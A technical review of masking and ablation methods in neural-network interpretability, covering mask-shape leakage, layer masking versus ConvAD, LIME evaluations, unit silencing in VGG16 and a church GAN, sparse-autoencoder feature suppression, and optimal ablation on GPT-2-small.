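Mask-shape leakage can occur even without the retraining that Rong and colleagues studied. An ordinary classifier can infer the class from the outline of the filled hole if the hole is shaped like the object.

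Balasubramanian and Feizi designed a control for this:

1. Take photographs that the network classifies correctly, with human outlines of the objects.
2. Hide the object exactly along its outline and measure accuracy.
3. Cut the mask into four quarters of 112×112 pixels and move each quarter to the opposite corner.
4. Hide the area under this broken mask and measure accuracy again.
5. Repeat both measurements with each masking method and compare the differences.

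The broken mask covers the same number of pixels with the same fill, but its outline no longer resembles the object. It also uncovers parts of the object, so accuracy should rise for that reason alone. Roughly,

broken-mask accuracy − object-mask accuracy = value of the uncovered parts − value of the outline

The photographs and masks are the same for every method, so Balasubramanian and Feizi assume that the uncovered parts contribute the same amount each time. A smaller difference then means a more informative outline. If the uncovered parts contribute 40 percentage points, and the outline contributes 15 with grey and 5 with layer masking, the differences are 25 and 35 points. From these differences alone, an experimenter can infer that the outline contributes 10 points more with grey than with layer masking, but not how much it contributes with either.

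The assumption of equal value is doubtful. If grey shapes confuse a network, it may also make poor use of the uncovered parts, which would shrink the difference even without leakage. The object-mask accuracy alone is more convincing. Layer masking had the lowest average accuracy when the object was hidden and the highest with the broken mask. If it only disturbed the network less, it should have had the highest accuracy in both cases. Its low accuracy with the object hidden suggests that the other fills gave the network information about the object.

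The effect was clearest for objects with a distinctive shape and a colour close to the fill. Obelisks are often grey and sunglasses are often black, so a grey or black hole along the outline looks almost like the object. For both classes, the difference was much smaller with black and grey fills than with layer masking. For T-shirts the difference could be negative, meaning the network did better with the whole shirt hidden than with parts of it showing.

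When a mask's outline reveals the shape of the object it hides, it makes the visible features look more important than they are. For example, an experimenter who masks a pair of sunglasses and finds that the prediction doesn't change might conclude that the network relies on the face, when it is still responding to the shape of the sunglasses.

Filling the hole can also lead an experimenter to underestimate how much the visible surroundings contribute, because the prediction can fail when the filled hole looks like a different class. With a black fill, the network often mistook prairie grouse for black grouse, a related bird. It also mistook the bee eater, another bird, for a kite or a vulture. Layer masking gave higher accuracy for these birds.

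These birds also complicate the control, in which a large difference is supposed to mean that the outline has little effect. A black bird-shaped hole misleads the network, which lowers accuracy with the object mask and makes the difference larger. In an average over many classes, outlines that help and outlines that mislead partly cancel, so the average can understate how strongly the network responds to outlines.

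Balasubramanian and Feizi point out two problems with using a neutral shape, such as a rectangle, as the mask. A rectangle over the sunglasses would also hide the nose and ears, which the experimenter may want to keep visible. It could also lead the network to predict another class, such as "crate". Another possible check is to place sunglasses-shaped holes in unrelated photographs and count how often the network predicts "sunglasses". This would measure the effect of the outline with none of the object visible.

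### Networks that have seen grey during training

Many recent networks train on randomly altered images, where grey often fills areas that were erased or left empty. These networks work well with a grey mask. The table gives the accuracy area for random squares.

| Network | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 0.220 | 0.288 | 0.609 |
| AlexNet | 0.115 | 0.181 | 0.449 |
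| SqueezeNet | 0.117 | 0.154 | 0.472 |
| DenseNet | 0.173 | 0.256 | 0.477 |
| ResNet-50, trained with grey | 0.651 | 0.723 | 0.605 |
| MobileNet-v3, trained with grey | 0.272 | 0.621 | 0.605 |
| EfficientNet, trained with grey | 0.252 | 0.661 | 0.561 |

For the three networks trained with grey, a grey fill scores better than layer masking, which they did not encounter in training. In MobileNet and EfficientNet, the benefit hardly extends to a black fill, so these networks seem to have learned to tolerate grey specifically. In DenseNet, the grey fill's advantage over layer masking nearly disappears with irregular segments, and both methods score 0.456 with Quickshift segments in random order.

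AlexNet is a useful case because it has no skip connections. Its first filter is 11 pixels wide with a stride of 4, so a 16-pixel hole is at most two cells wide after the first layer. The 3×3 pooling that follows closes the hole, although at high masking rates neighbouring squares merge into larger holes that last longer. Once a hole has closed, AlexNet processes the padded values there as if they were visible. Even so, its score with layer masking is about two and a half times its score with grey squares. A closed hole is evidently much less harmful to classification than a grey square, although this doesn't show much about what any one unit does there.

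The ResNet-50 still used outlines even though its training images contained grey areas. When Balasubramanian and Feizi repeated the broken-mask experiment on it, the difference for sunglasses and megaliths was still smaller with black and grey than with layer masking. This is probably because the shape of a grey area in a training image is unrelated to the class. Training can make the network robust to grey areas while it still recognises a megalith from a grey silhouette, because nothing in the training penalises this.

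Balasubramanian and Feizi therefore recommend choosing the method to suit the network and the object. Masks over pizzas and crates often cover most of the picture, and their outlines reveal little about the class. For these objects, grey worked best with the broken mask when the network had been trained with grey. For an obelisk, layer masking is safer.

### LIME with layer masking

A better way of hiding segments should improve LIME's scores. Balasubramanian and Feizi ran LIME on 512 photographs with 500 random sets each, and judged the results in three ways:

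- They replaced the 20 highest-ranked segments with grey and measured accuracy, where a lower value suggests that LIME found segments the network needs.
- They calculated an alignment score, the cosine similarity between the LIME scores and the human outline of the object, which is about 0 for a random ranking.
- They measured the overlap (IoU) between the top 20 segments and the object.

| Segments | Fill used by LIME | Accuracy without top 20 | Alignment | Overlap |
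|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Black | 0.701 | 0.020 | 0.087 |
| Squares | Grey | 0.609 | 0.078 | 0.113 |
| Squares | Layer masking | 0.334 | 0.250 | 0.186 |
| SLIC | Black | 0.740 | 0.092 | 0.131 |
| SLIC | Grey | 0.574 | 0.171 | 0.172 |
| SLIC | Layer masking | 0.406 | 0.280 | 0.216 |
| Quickshift | Black | 0.570 | 0.138 | 0.186 |
| Quickshift | Grey | 0.348 | 0.231 | 0.231 |
| Quickshift | Layer masking | 0.229 | 0.324 | 0.273 |

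Layer masking did best on every measure. Accuracy after removal depends on the fill used in the deletion test, which was grey for all three rankings. This should favour the ranking LIME made with grey, because the same fill is used to produce the ranking and to score it. Layer masking still did better, which strengthens the result for this ResNet-50. But a grey fill can lower accuracy by disrupting the network's processing as well as by hiding information needed for classification, so the test doesn't show that the top 20 segments were the most important.

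The results for other networks, based on 200 photographs each, are less consistent. In MobileNet and EfficientNet, LIME with grey did better in the grey deletion test, but layer masking aligned better with the objects, so the choice between them depends on which measure the experimenter trusts. With squares in MobileNet, for example, accuracy after removal was 0.526 for grey and 0.656 for layer masking (lower is better), while alignment was 0.167 for grey and 0.203 for layer masking (higher is better).

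The paper's text also claims that layer masking is best on all measures for DenseNet, but in its table grey does better on accuracy after removal. Grey scored 0.276 and layer masking 0.312 for Quickshift, and 0.495 and 0.500 for SLIC. These gaps are small for 200 photographs, where an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

The meaning of the overlap scores depends on the size of the object. If the object covers 30% of the picture, 20 squares chosen at random from the 196 would score about 0.08, and 20 squares entirely inside the object would score 0.34. The score for black, 0.087, would then be close to chance. Layer masking's score of 0.186 would mean that about 62% of the top squares lie on the object, roughly twice the share expected by chance.

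Both alignment and overlap assume that the network uses the object. If it recognises skis mainly by the snow around them, a correct explanation would highlight the snow and score poorly. Balasubramanian and Feizi also show a photograph of a cat and a dog. LIME with grey masking gave parts of the cat a positive weight for "Bernese mountain dog", while layer masking placed the positive weight on the dog, which they describe as closer to human intuition. Intuition about a network can be wrong, so a photograph with a planted cue that the network is known to use would be a better test.

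### Features just before the output

LIME fits a linear model, so it works best when the effects of different segments add up. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested whether they do for the network's features, the averaged responses of its last layer before classification. They cut each photograph into squares, ran the network with one square visible at a time, and added up the features. They used cosine similarity to compare the sum with the features of the whole photograph.

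| Size of squares | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 56 pixels | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 32 pixels | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| 16 pixels | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.65 |

This comes closer to testing hidden units than any measure based on accuracy. The similarity values need careful interpretation because a ResNet's features are never negative, so even unrelated photographs have a similarity above zero. Cosine similarity also ignores the size of the responses.

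In a related test, Balasubramanian and Feizi shrank two different photographs, surrounded each with an empty border, and masked the border. If the network responds only to the photograph, the features of the two should differ about as much as they did at full size. As the photographs became smaller, the similarity between their features changed much more with a black or grey fill than with layer masking. With those fills, the features increasingly reflected the border.

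They also report that the size of the features grows in proportion to the visible area under layer masking. The rescaling step divides by the visible share to prevent this growth, so they presumably left it out of this measurement. Including or omitting the step can change a unit's averaged response severalfold without affecting its activation map.

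## Activation-Deactivation: switching off the positions behind the mask

Layer masking refills the masked region at every layer so that the filters along its edge receive plausible input. In October 2025, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler proposed a different rule in *Activation-Deactivation*. The network receives the whole image, including the masked part, and the experimenter switches off the positions in each activation map that depend too much on masked pixels. Their version for convolutional networks, ConvAD, works on a trained network without further training and needs no fill colour.

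### The algorithm

1. Give the network the original image and a separate mask m, which is 1 for visible pixels and 0 for hidden ones.
2. After each convolution, calculate the visible share of the window behind every output position.
3. Set the activation to zero, in every unit of the layer, wherever this share does not exceed a threshold τ.
4. Pass the surviving positions on as the mask for the next layer.

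For a filter k cells wide, the visible share at position p is the average of the mask over the window:

s(p) = (1/k²) · Σ m(q), for all cells q under the filter

ConvAD compares s with τ at checkpoints. There is at least one between any two successive convolutions, because a convolution mixes neighbouring positions and would carry hidden content outwards. There is another wherever the map changes size, for example at a pooling layer. The checkpoint comes after the ReLU and any normalisation, just before the next convolution, because normalisation shifts each unit's values and could turn a zero into a nonzero value.

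A window can be fully visible, fully hidden or mixed. Fully visible windows have no hidden content to leak. Fully hidden windows have a visible share of 0, so any τ of zero or more switches them off. In a mixed window, the activation combines visible evidence with hidden content, and τ determines whether the experimenter keeps or discards both.

### Position 6 again

In the row of eight 5s with positions 4 and 5 hidden, the window at position 6 covers positions 5, 6 and 7. Two of the three (0.67) are visible, so τ = 0 keeps the position and τ = 0.7 discards it. With a black fill, the edge detector (−1, 0, 1) falsely responded with 5 here. ConvAD applies the filter to the original pixel at position 5, so the response is 5 − 5 = 0, removing the false edge.

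However, the value at position 6 now depends on a pixel that is supposed to be hidden. If positions 4 and 5 contain the bright bar of 9s, the filter gives 5 − 9 = −4. Since position 7 is visible and equals 5, the hidden pixel must be 9. The ReLU turns −4 into 0, which reveals only that the hidden pixel is at least as bright as position 7. At position 3 the result is 9 − 5 = 4, which the ReLU leaves unchanged, so it still reveals the hidden pixel's exact value.

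The table shows the responses to the row with the bar, after the ReLU.

| Position | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible share | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| No mask | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Black fill | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Neighbour padding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvAD, τ = 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ConvAD, τ = 0.5 | 0 | 4 | off | off | 0 | 0 |
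| ConvAD, τ = 0.7 | 0 | off | off | off | off | 0 |

With τ = 0, the responses are the same as without a mask. An experimenter would conclude that hiding the bar doesn't affect this unit, although the unit responds only to the bar.

Setting τ = 0.7 removes the leak, but it also removes whatever the visible pixels contributed at positions 3 and 6. If a second layer also has filters three cells wide and no padding at the ends, each of its windows contains at most one surviving position. The same threshold then switches off every position in that layer, although six of the eight input pixels were visible.

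### Leakage in wider filters

Real networks often begin with a wider filter, which reaches further into the hole. The first filter of ResNet-50 is 7 pixels wide and moves 2 pixels at a time. If a hidden 16×16 patch is aligned with the usual grid and τ = 0, every pixel outside a 5×5 block near the patch's centre shares at least one window with a visible pixel. So about 90% of the hidden pixels can influence an activation that survives the first checkpoint.

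Raising τ to 0.7 reduces this leak but doesn't eliminate it. A 7×7 window with two of its seven columns in the hole has a visible share of 35/49, or 0.71, so it still passes the threshold. Excluding every mixed window would require a τ of at least 48/49, which is the strictest mask-update rule, and under that rule the visible region can vanish.

A simple check for leakage is to replace the hidden pixels with noise, keep the mask unchanged, and run ConvAD again. Any change in the response must come from pixels that should have had no influence. Layer masking always passes this check because it deletes the hidden pixels before the first convolution.

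### Compared with layer masking

At τ = 0, ConvAD and layer masking both count an output as visible if its window contains at least one visible cell. The hole therefore closes at the same rate with both methods in a plain stack of layers. For 3×3 filters along a straight edge, raising τ to 0.5 keeps the hole the same width, and raising it to 0.7 widens the hole by one cell on each side per layer.

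In ConvAD, the first convolution receives the original pixels in the masked region. Later convolutions receive zeros, rather than padding, wherever a checkpoint has switched a position off.

Those zeros can bring back the false edge one layer later. Suppose a longer row of 5s has six hidden pixels, and the first layer averages each pixel with its two neighbours. The result is 5 everywhere, but with τ = 0, ConvAD sets the four middle positions of the hole to zero. An edge detector in the second layer subtracts one of these zeros from a 5 and responds with 5 at the right-hand end of the hole, although the image is uniform there. Neighbour padding would have supplied a 5 in place of the zero.

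A single unit is often zero after a ReLU, but it is probably rare for all the units of a layer to be zero at the same position. Later layers may have received few such inputs in training, so the out-of-distribution problem can move from the image to the activation maps.

In the closest test of this, Balasubramanian and Feizi found that layer masking was hardly better than a grey fill when it left zeros in the masked region. This version also zeroed the hidden pixels before the first convolution, so it is not a test of ConvAD. But it suggests that carrying a mask through the network achieves little if the filters along the mask's edge still receive zeros.

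*AIM* (Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026) describes a similar trade-off for input masking. Filling masked areas with zeros may create unnatural inputs, while interpolation may leave information that helps the prediction. Neighbour padding also interpolates, so it can restore predictable content, but it cannot reveal a hidden pixel's value.

The methods also differ in how they average each activation map at the end of the network. Layer masking averages over only the visible part of the map, whereas ConvAD includes the hidden positions as zeros. If half of a map is hidden and the unit responds with 2 everywhere else, its average is 1 in ConvAD and 2 in layer masking. ConvAD therefore tends to make a classifier less confident as more of the image is hidden, even if the hidden part was irrelevant.

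### What the theorem covers

Chanchal and colleagues prove that adding ConvAD doesn't change the network's output when nothing is masked. If all the mask values are 1, their average in any window is k² · (1/k²) = 1. Every position therefore stays active at every checkpoint, and each layer receives the same input as it would without ConvAD.

In the proof, the padding that networks add around an image counts as visible. If code counted it as hidden, the result would not hold, because a 3×3 window at the edge of an unmasked image would have a visible share of 6/9. With τ = 0.7, the network would switch off the positions along the border of every image.

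The theorem usefully guarantees that the tool doesn't alter the network it is supposed to explain. It guarantees nothing about masked images, where the leak and the zeros occur. A black fill doesn't alter the network either, since an input mask that hides nothing leaves the output unchanged.

### Pasting explanations onto other backgrounds

The experiments measured the predictions of three classifiers, not the activations of hidden units. Chanchal and colleagues used 150 images from each of three datasets. They compared ConvAD with four fill values: the minimum, the maximum, the average and zero. For each image and method, the test had three stages:

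1. Find a small set of pixels that is enough for the network to keep its original prediction when everything else is hidden. This set is the explanation.
2. Cut the explanation out and paste it onto 100 backgrounds.
3. Count how often the network still predicts the original class.

They call an explanation robust if it keeps its class on many backgrounds. ConvAD's explanations were consistently more robust than those found with fill values, by up to 62.5%, though the typical gain may be much smaller.

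In a later version of the paper (2026), they report results for ResNet-50, RegNet-Y and EfficientNet-V2 on ImageNet, a second ImageNet test set and PASCAL VOC. They also vary how much of the network's original confidence an explanation must preserve. At a setting of 0.9, for example, it must preserve at least 90%. The explanations come from LIME, Grad-CAM and ReX, a search tool that Chockler and Kelly had developed earlier with others.

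The new version includes plain colours and ordinary pictures as backgrounds. Plain colours are the easier test, because the network has no strong prediction for them and a pasted fragment can easily change its prediction. In an ordinary picture, the fragment must override the existing content. Chanchal and colleagues report that ConvAD does better on both.

Both kinds of composite are artificial. A fragment of a dog on a plain blue background is an input-masked image with a blue fill and a hard outline. The test therefore measures whether an explanation works across many fills. This gives ConvAD an advantage over methods that select explanations using a black fill, because its explanations aren't selected for any particular fill. That advantage may have little to do with what the network uses in the original photograph. When the backgrounds are ordinary pictures, the fragment also has to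 compete with unrelated objects, which a preservation test normally tries to avoid.

### Larger explanations are easier to keep

The size of the explanations also complicates the result, because a fragment that contains more of the original photograph should keep its class more easily, whichever method selected it. The table gives the average share of the image that ReX's explanations cover on ImageNet at a confidence setting of 0.9.

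| Network | Minimum | Maximum | Zero | Average | ConvAD | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 20.3% | 21.8% | 11.0% | 13.0% | 23.8% | 7.7% |
| RegNet-Y | 10.2% | 9.7% | 6.3% | 6.7% | 15.9% | 15.1% |
| EfficientNet-V2 | 18.3% | 18.5% | 17.4% | 17.4% | 26.7% | 19.2% |

In all three networks, ConvAD's explanations are larger than those from any of the four fills. For RegNet-Y, they are about 2.5 times as large as those found with the zero fill. The final averaging may be one reason. If it lowers the network's confidence whenever pixels are hidden, regardless of their content, the search has to keep more of the image to reach 90%.

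The problem is clearest for Grad-CAM, which calculates its map from the intact image. By the theorem, ConvAD doesn't affect that map. If the search adds pixels from the highest-ranked down until the prediction holds, ConvAD can change how many pixels it keeps but not their order. Any gain in robustness would then come entirely from the change in the explanation's size.

Size can't fully explain ConvAD's greater robustness, though. For ResNet-50 on PASCAL VOC, ReX's explanations averaged 8.4% of the image with ConvAD and 13.3% with the minimum fill, yet Chanchal and colleagues report that ConvAD was more robust than every fill on this dataset too. Larger explanations may also be more accurate, if a fill value makes some fragments look sufficient only because their outline or colour helps the classifier. Enlarging the fill-based explanations to the same area as ConvAD's before pasting them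 would separate the effect of size from that of accuracy.

The robustness results are also weak evidence that leakage was limited. If hidden pixels had contributed much to the predictions during the search, the explanations would have been too small to work alone, and many would have failed on new backgrounds. But extra area could have made up for some leakage, so the noise check would be a more direct test.

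Chanchal and colleagues also tested whether explanations found with one network transfer to a second, and ConvAD did better than the fills and layer masking. They interpret successful transfer as a sign that the explanation contains discriminative features rather than a shortcut, but two networks trained on the same photographs may have learned the same shortcut. Explanation size also matters in this test. They dismiss the high transfer of one simplified version of layer masking because its explanations contained most of the image, and the same objection applies to ConvAD to a lesser degree.

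### The published comparison with layer masking

In the 2026 version, Chanchal and colleagues compare ConvAD directly with layer masking and report that ConvAD's explanations are more robust. The comparison on RegNet-Y is the most informative, because the two methods' explanations are nearly the same size (15.9% and 15.1%) and they still describe a large difference in robustness.

The results for ResNet-50 are harder to trust. A stricter confidence setting should normally require more pixels. With Grad-CAM, lowering the setting from 0.9 to 0 did reduce the average size of ConvAD's explanations, from 51% to 21%, but the size stayed at 7% with layer masking and was 4.7% at every setting with LIME.

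Layer masking's rescaled average could cause some of this, since it can make a network very confident from a small visible area. Another possible cause is a bug in the code, which might also explain the mismatch on unmasked images mentioned earlier. In that case, layer masking would work better than the comparison shows.

They also measured how often each method found an explanation within a given range of confidence. ConvAD succeeded about twice as often as layer masking on ResNet-50, but only 15% more often on EfficientNet-V2, and layer masking was 3% ahead on RegNet-Y.

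The comparison does not settle which method is better for studying a hidden unit. Layer masking keeps the masked pixels out completely, which matters most when the experimenter wants to know whether a unit depends on them. ConvAD with a high threshold avoids invented values along the mask's edge but discards some visible evidence. Its activation maps also contain zeros both where the unit did not respond to its input and where a checkpoint switched it off. An experimenter who averages a unit's map should therefore keep the mask for that layer and count only the positions that were not switched off.

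## Silencing units and ranges of activation

Unit ablation switches off a unit at every position, whereas ConvAD switches off some positions in all the units of a layer. The resulting change in the output depends on how later layers use the ablated unit as well as on what it responds to.

These two factors are easiest to separate in a network that averages each activation map and then computes a class score as a weighted sum of the averages:

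score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + constant

Setting unit 1 to zero lowers the score by w₁a₁, its weight times its response. Silencing a unit with an average response of 10 and a weight of 0.1 lowers the score by 1 on average, and so does silencing a unit with an average response of 1 and a weight of 1. Silencing a unit with a weight of 0 doesn't change the score, however reliably the unit responds to dogs.

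In earlier layers, the drop also depends on the other units. If two units respond to snow and the next layer takes the larger of their values, silencing one may change nothing, just as hiding one of two eyes changed nothing in the sliding-patch example.

### The units behind "ski resort"

Bau and colleagues silenced each of the 512 units in VGG16's last convolutional layer, one at a time. For each of 365 scene classes, they measured how much this lowered the network's accuracy at telling the class from all the others. They ranked the units by this drop on the training images, then silenced groups of units and measured accuracy on new images. The table shows the results for ski resorts.

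| Units silenced | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| (Guessing) | 50% | 0.27% |

The middle column weights ski resorts and other scenes equally. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, a score of 81.4% means it recognises about 63% of ski resorts, and 53.5% means it recognises about 7%.

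Silencing 492 units disturbs the network far more than silencing four, yet it harmed the recognition of ski resorts less. The harm from silencing the four units is therefore hard to explain as general disruption. The last column supports this, because silencing the 20 units that matter most for ski resorts lowered accuracy over all classes by only 0.7 percentage points. The other classes showed the same pattern. Silencing the 20 most important units for a class lowered its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while silencing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

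Ranking units one at a time could miss units that duplicate each other. Silencing all 492 low-ranked units together is a good check for this because it removes any duplicates among them at the same time. Bau and colleagues also found that removing some of the least important units for a class could improve accuracy on it, so some units apparently interfere with recognizing that class.

### From labels to effects

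Bau and colleagues used ablation to rank units by their importance for ski resorts, and the top four were labelled snow, mountains, houses and trees. The labels and the ranking were produced independently. The labels suggest what the units respond to, and the ablation shows that the classifier uses those units.

The agreement would be more convincing if someone had predicted it. Trees and houses appear in many scenes, so such labels easily seem plausible after the ablation has identified the units. A stricter test would be to choose units by their labels and then measure the effect of silencing them.

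Bau and colleagues took a GAN that generates pictures of churches and silenced the 20 units that best matched trees. The area covered by trees fell by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed, and the network drew the walls that the trees had hidden. Almost half of the tree area remained, so other units must also help to draw trees.

They also forced 20 "door" units to a high value at chosen positions. This readily added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or the sky. The effect of a unit therefore depends on the activations of the other units, and an ablation result from one kind of picture may not hold for another.

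Adversarial attacks, which change an image imperceptibly so that the network misclassifies it, provide further evidence from the classifier. Over 1,000 attacked images, the units whose peak activation changed most were those the ablations had ranked as important to the original class or the new one.

### Silencing part of a unit's range

Network Dissection labels a unit from its highest activations only. Those activations would be enough if the lower ones had no effect on the later layers. La Rosa and colleagues tested whether lower activations matter by masking one range of activations at a time in the last layer before the classifier and counting how often the predicted class changed.

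| Activations masked | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| Top 0.5% | 12.9% |
| Range 1 (lowest) | 9.7% |
| Range 2 | 12.9% |
| Range 3 | 12.3% |
| Range 4 | 11.6% |
| Range 5 (highest) | 13.8% |

Masking the top 0.5% of a unit's activations changed about as many predictions as masking a middle range. In his thesis, La Rosa concludes that networks use activations of all sizes. A label based on the top 0.5% may correctly describe what excites the unit most, but it leaves out activity that affects the output. Someone who uses such a label to predict what the classifier would lose without the unit could miss much of the effect.

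However, the ranges differ greatly in size. In the ResNet18 scene classifier, the lowest range took up about a third of the labelled area, and probably a similar share of the whole image, because its labels had little to do with content. That is roughly 70 times as many positions as the top 0.5%, yet masking them changed fewer predictions. Per position, the highest activations seem to matter far more.

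The result also doesn't show that different activation ranges convey different concepts to the classifier. ResNet18 averages each activation map just before classification. A map with one position at 10 and a map with twenty positions at 0.5 have the same average if all their other positions are zero, so the classifier receives the same value from both. Weak activations may change the prediction because there are many of them. Masking randomly chosen activations with the same total would test whether the range itself matters.

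*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), a study of language models, reports that masking only the range of activation associated with a concept harmed that concept about as much as masking the neurons entirely, with less damage to other concepts. Some of this advantage may come from changing fewer values.

### Blurring a patch and suppressing a feature

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts a layer's activations into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Researchers call each entry in the list a feature and hope it matches a single concept more closely than a unit does.

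Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a sparse autoencoder to compare input masking with ablation on the same images. Sharma trained a ConvNeXt, a recent type of convolutional network, to distinguish 70 families of aircraft, and it reached 92.2% accuracy. Its last feature map has 49 positions with 768 activations each, and the autoencoder converted the activations at each position into 8,192 features.

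Sharma picked eight features that seemed to respond to recognisable things, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. For each feature, Sharma took the 50 image patches that activated it most and tried two interventions. In the first, Sharma blurred the patch in the image. In the second, Sharma set the feature to zero inside the network, converted the features back into activations and ran the remaining layers. The table gives the average drop in the logit of the correct class.

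| Intervention | Drop in logit | Drop with a random patch or feature | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur one patch | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5% |
| Blur 3×3 patches | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22.0% |
| Suppress the feature at one position | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Suppress the feature at all positions | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0% |

Suppressing a feature at one position has a tiny effect partly because the network averages over 49 positions before classifying. Suppressing the feature everywhere had 14 times the effect, but still lowered the logit by only 2% as much as blurring the larger region did.

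Blurring can't remove more of a feature than setting it to zero everywhere does, so losing the feature explains very little of the blur's effect. The rest must come from other features that the blur changed, either by removing content or by adding something unfamiliar. Judging by the random patches, blurring any part of the picture accounts for up to a quarter of the drop. This control would be better if the random patches always lay on the aircraft, since some may show only background.

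The two tests also rank the features differently. The feature for flap track fairings (the pods under a wing that house the flap mechanism) had the largest drop from blurring the larger region, 5.846, and the smallest from suppression at all positions, 0.012. Across all eight features, the rank correlation between the two drops is about −0.07, though eight is too few for a precise estimate.

Here, blurring the region caused a large drop in the logit and suppressing the feature did not, which means that the region matters but most of its evidence reaches the classifier through other features. If both had lowered the logit by similar amounts, the feature would probably carry most of the evidence in that region. A large drop from suppression alone could mean that content outside the blurred region activates the feature, or that the feature responds to the blur.

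The random-feature control is weaker than it looks. If most features are zero at a given position, a randomly chosen one will usually be inactive already, so suppressing it will change nothing. Choosing at random among the active features would be fairer. Sharma also suggests suppressing groups of related features, because the network may spread one concept over several of them.

### When one feature changes the prediction

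In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) found that changing a single feature in a vision transformer can change its prediction. In one example, lowering a feature that responded to blue feathers changed a classifier's label from "blue jay" to "Clark's nutcracker", a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a feature for yellow feathers changed "tropical kingbird" to "gray kingbird".

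Their procedure also corrects for what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Let x be the original activations, x̂ their reconstruction and x̂′ the reconstruction after the change to the feature. The later layers then receive

x′ = x̂′ + (x − x̂)

If the experimenter changes no feature, x̂′ equals x̂ and the later layers receive exactly x, so any change in the output must come from the change to the feature. Sharma instead passed the reconstruction itself to the later layers and measured the drops against an unedited reconstruction.

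Stevens and colleagues also tested a network that labels every part of a scene. They suppressed a "sand" feature at all positions, and the labels of the sandy areas changed to "earth, ground" and "water". The labels elsewhere hardly changed. They take this as evidence that the features are largely independent. But if the feature was inactive outside the sand, suppressing it there changed nothing.

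These results don't necessarily contradict Sharma's. The two kingbirds differ mainly in the colour of the chest, so a small change in the scores may be enough to change which one the network predicts. Stevens and colleagues also found their examples by exploring features interactively and don't report how often an intervention had the expected effect. The examples show that one feature can decide a prediction, but not that this is common.

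A feature's name needs checking as much as a unit's label does. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures of how interpretable such features are. The standard measures did not correlate with one another or with how well a language model could predict a feature's activations from a description of it. A feature that looks like "blue feathers" in its top images may therefore include other things, and suppressing it would remove those too.

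### What to put in place of the unit's output

Zero seems to mean that a unit contributes nothing, but it is a fill value like any other, and some units rarely or never output it. Suppose a unit's values for three images are 4, 5 and 9, and the network adds them directly to a class score. An experimenter could replace them in several ways:

- Zero replacement always uses 0.
- Mean replacement always uses the average, here 6.
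- Resampling uses the unit's value for a randomly chosen image, here 4, 5 or 9.
- Optimal replacement uses the constant that changes the output least, here 5.

The table shows how far each replacement moves the score, ignoring the direction. For resampling, it gives the average over the three possible draws.

| Replacement | Image with 4 | Image with 5 | Image with 9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
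| Zero | 4 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Mean | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Resampled | 2 | 1.67 | 3 | 2.22 |
| Optimal | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1.67 |

All four replacements remove all the information the unit's value could carry about the image. Replacing the value with zero still moves the score three times as far as replacing it with the mean, because zero also shifts the score to a level that this unit never produces.

Replacing a unit's values with zero can change the score less than replacing them with their mean. If the values are 0, 0 and 9, using zero changes the score by 3 on average, while using the mean of 3 changes it by 4. Many units are silent for most images after a ReLU, so zero may be a common value for the units that Bau and colleagues studied. It is also the usual value of a sparse feature. But in the DenseNet layer without a ReLU, zero lies in the middle of the range.

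Even a value that was common in training can distort what the later layers compute. Setting the snow unit to zero in a picture of a ski resort gives them the value they would get from a scene without snow, while other units may still respond to skiers and ski lifts. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of information that an ablation should measure. Spoofing can make the network process the image as if it were a different one, or combine signals that never occurred together in training.

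They proposed optimal replacement to reduce spoofing. If M(x) is the network's normal output for input x and M(x, a) its output with the component fixed at a, the optimal constant a* minimises the average loss

L( M(x, a), M(x) )

over the chosen inputs. They find it by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean.

No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower average loss than a*. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its loss is an average of their losses, none of which is below that of a*. In the example, the constants 4, 5 and 9 move the score by 2, 1.67 and 3 on average, respectively. Resampling moves it by the average of these three numbers, 2.22, which is more than the 1.67 for the constant 5.

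Li and Janson tested the replacements on GPT-2-small, a language model, using sentences in which it has to work out which of two people receives something. For the median component, the loss from optimal replacement was 11.1% of the loss from zero replacement, 33.0% of the loss from mean replacement and 17.7% of the loss from resampling. They define any loss above the optimal loss as spoofing, so spoofing made up about 89% of the measured effect of zero replacement for the median component.

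The comparison also included a method that takes the component's value from the same sentence with different names, which keeps most of the context intact. Optimal replacement ranked the components most similarly to this method, with a correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for the mean and 0.590 for zero. The nearest equivalent in vision would be to take the snow unit's value from the same photograph with the snow hidden, which would again require choosing a fill value.

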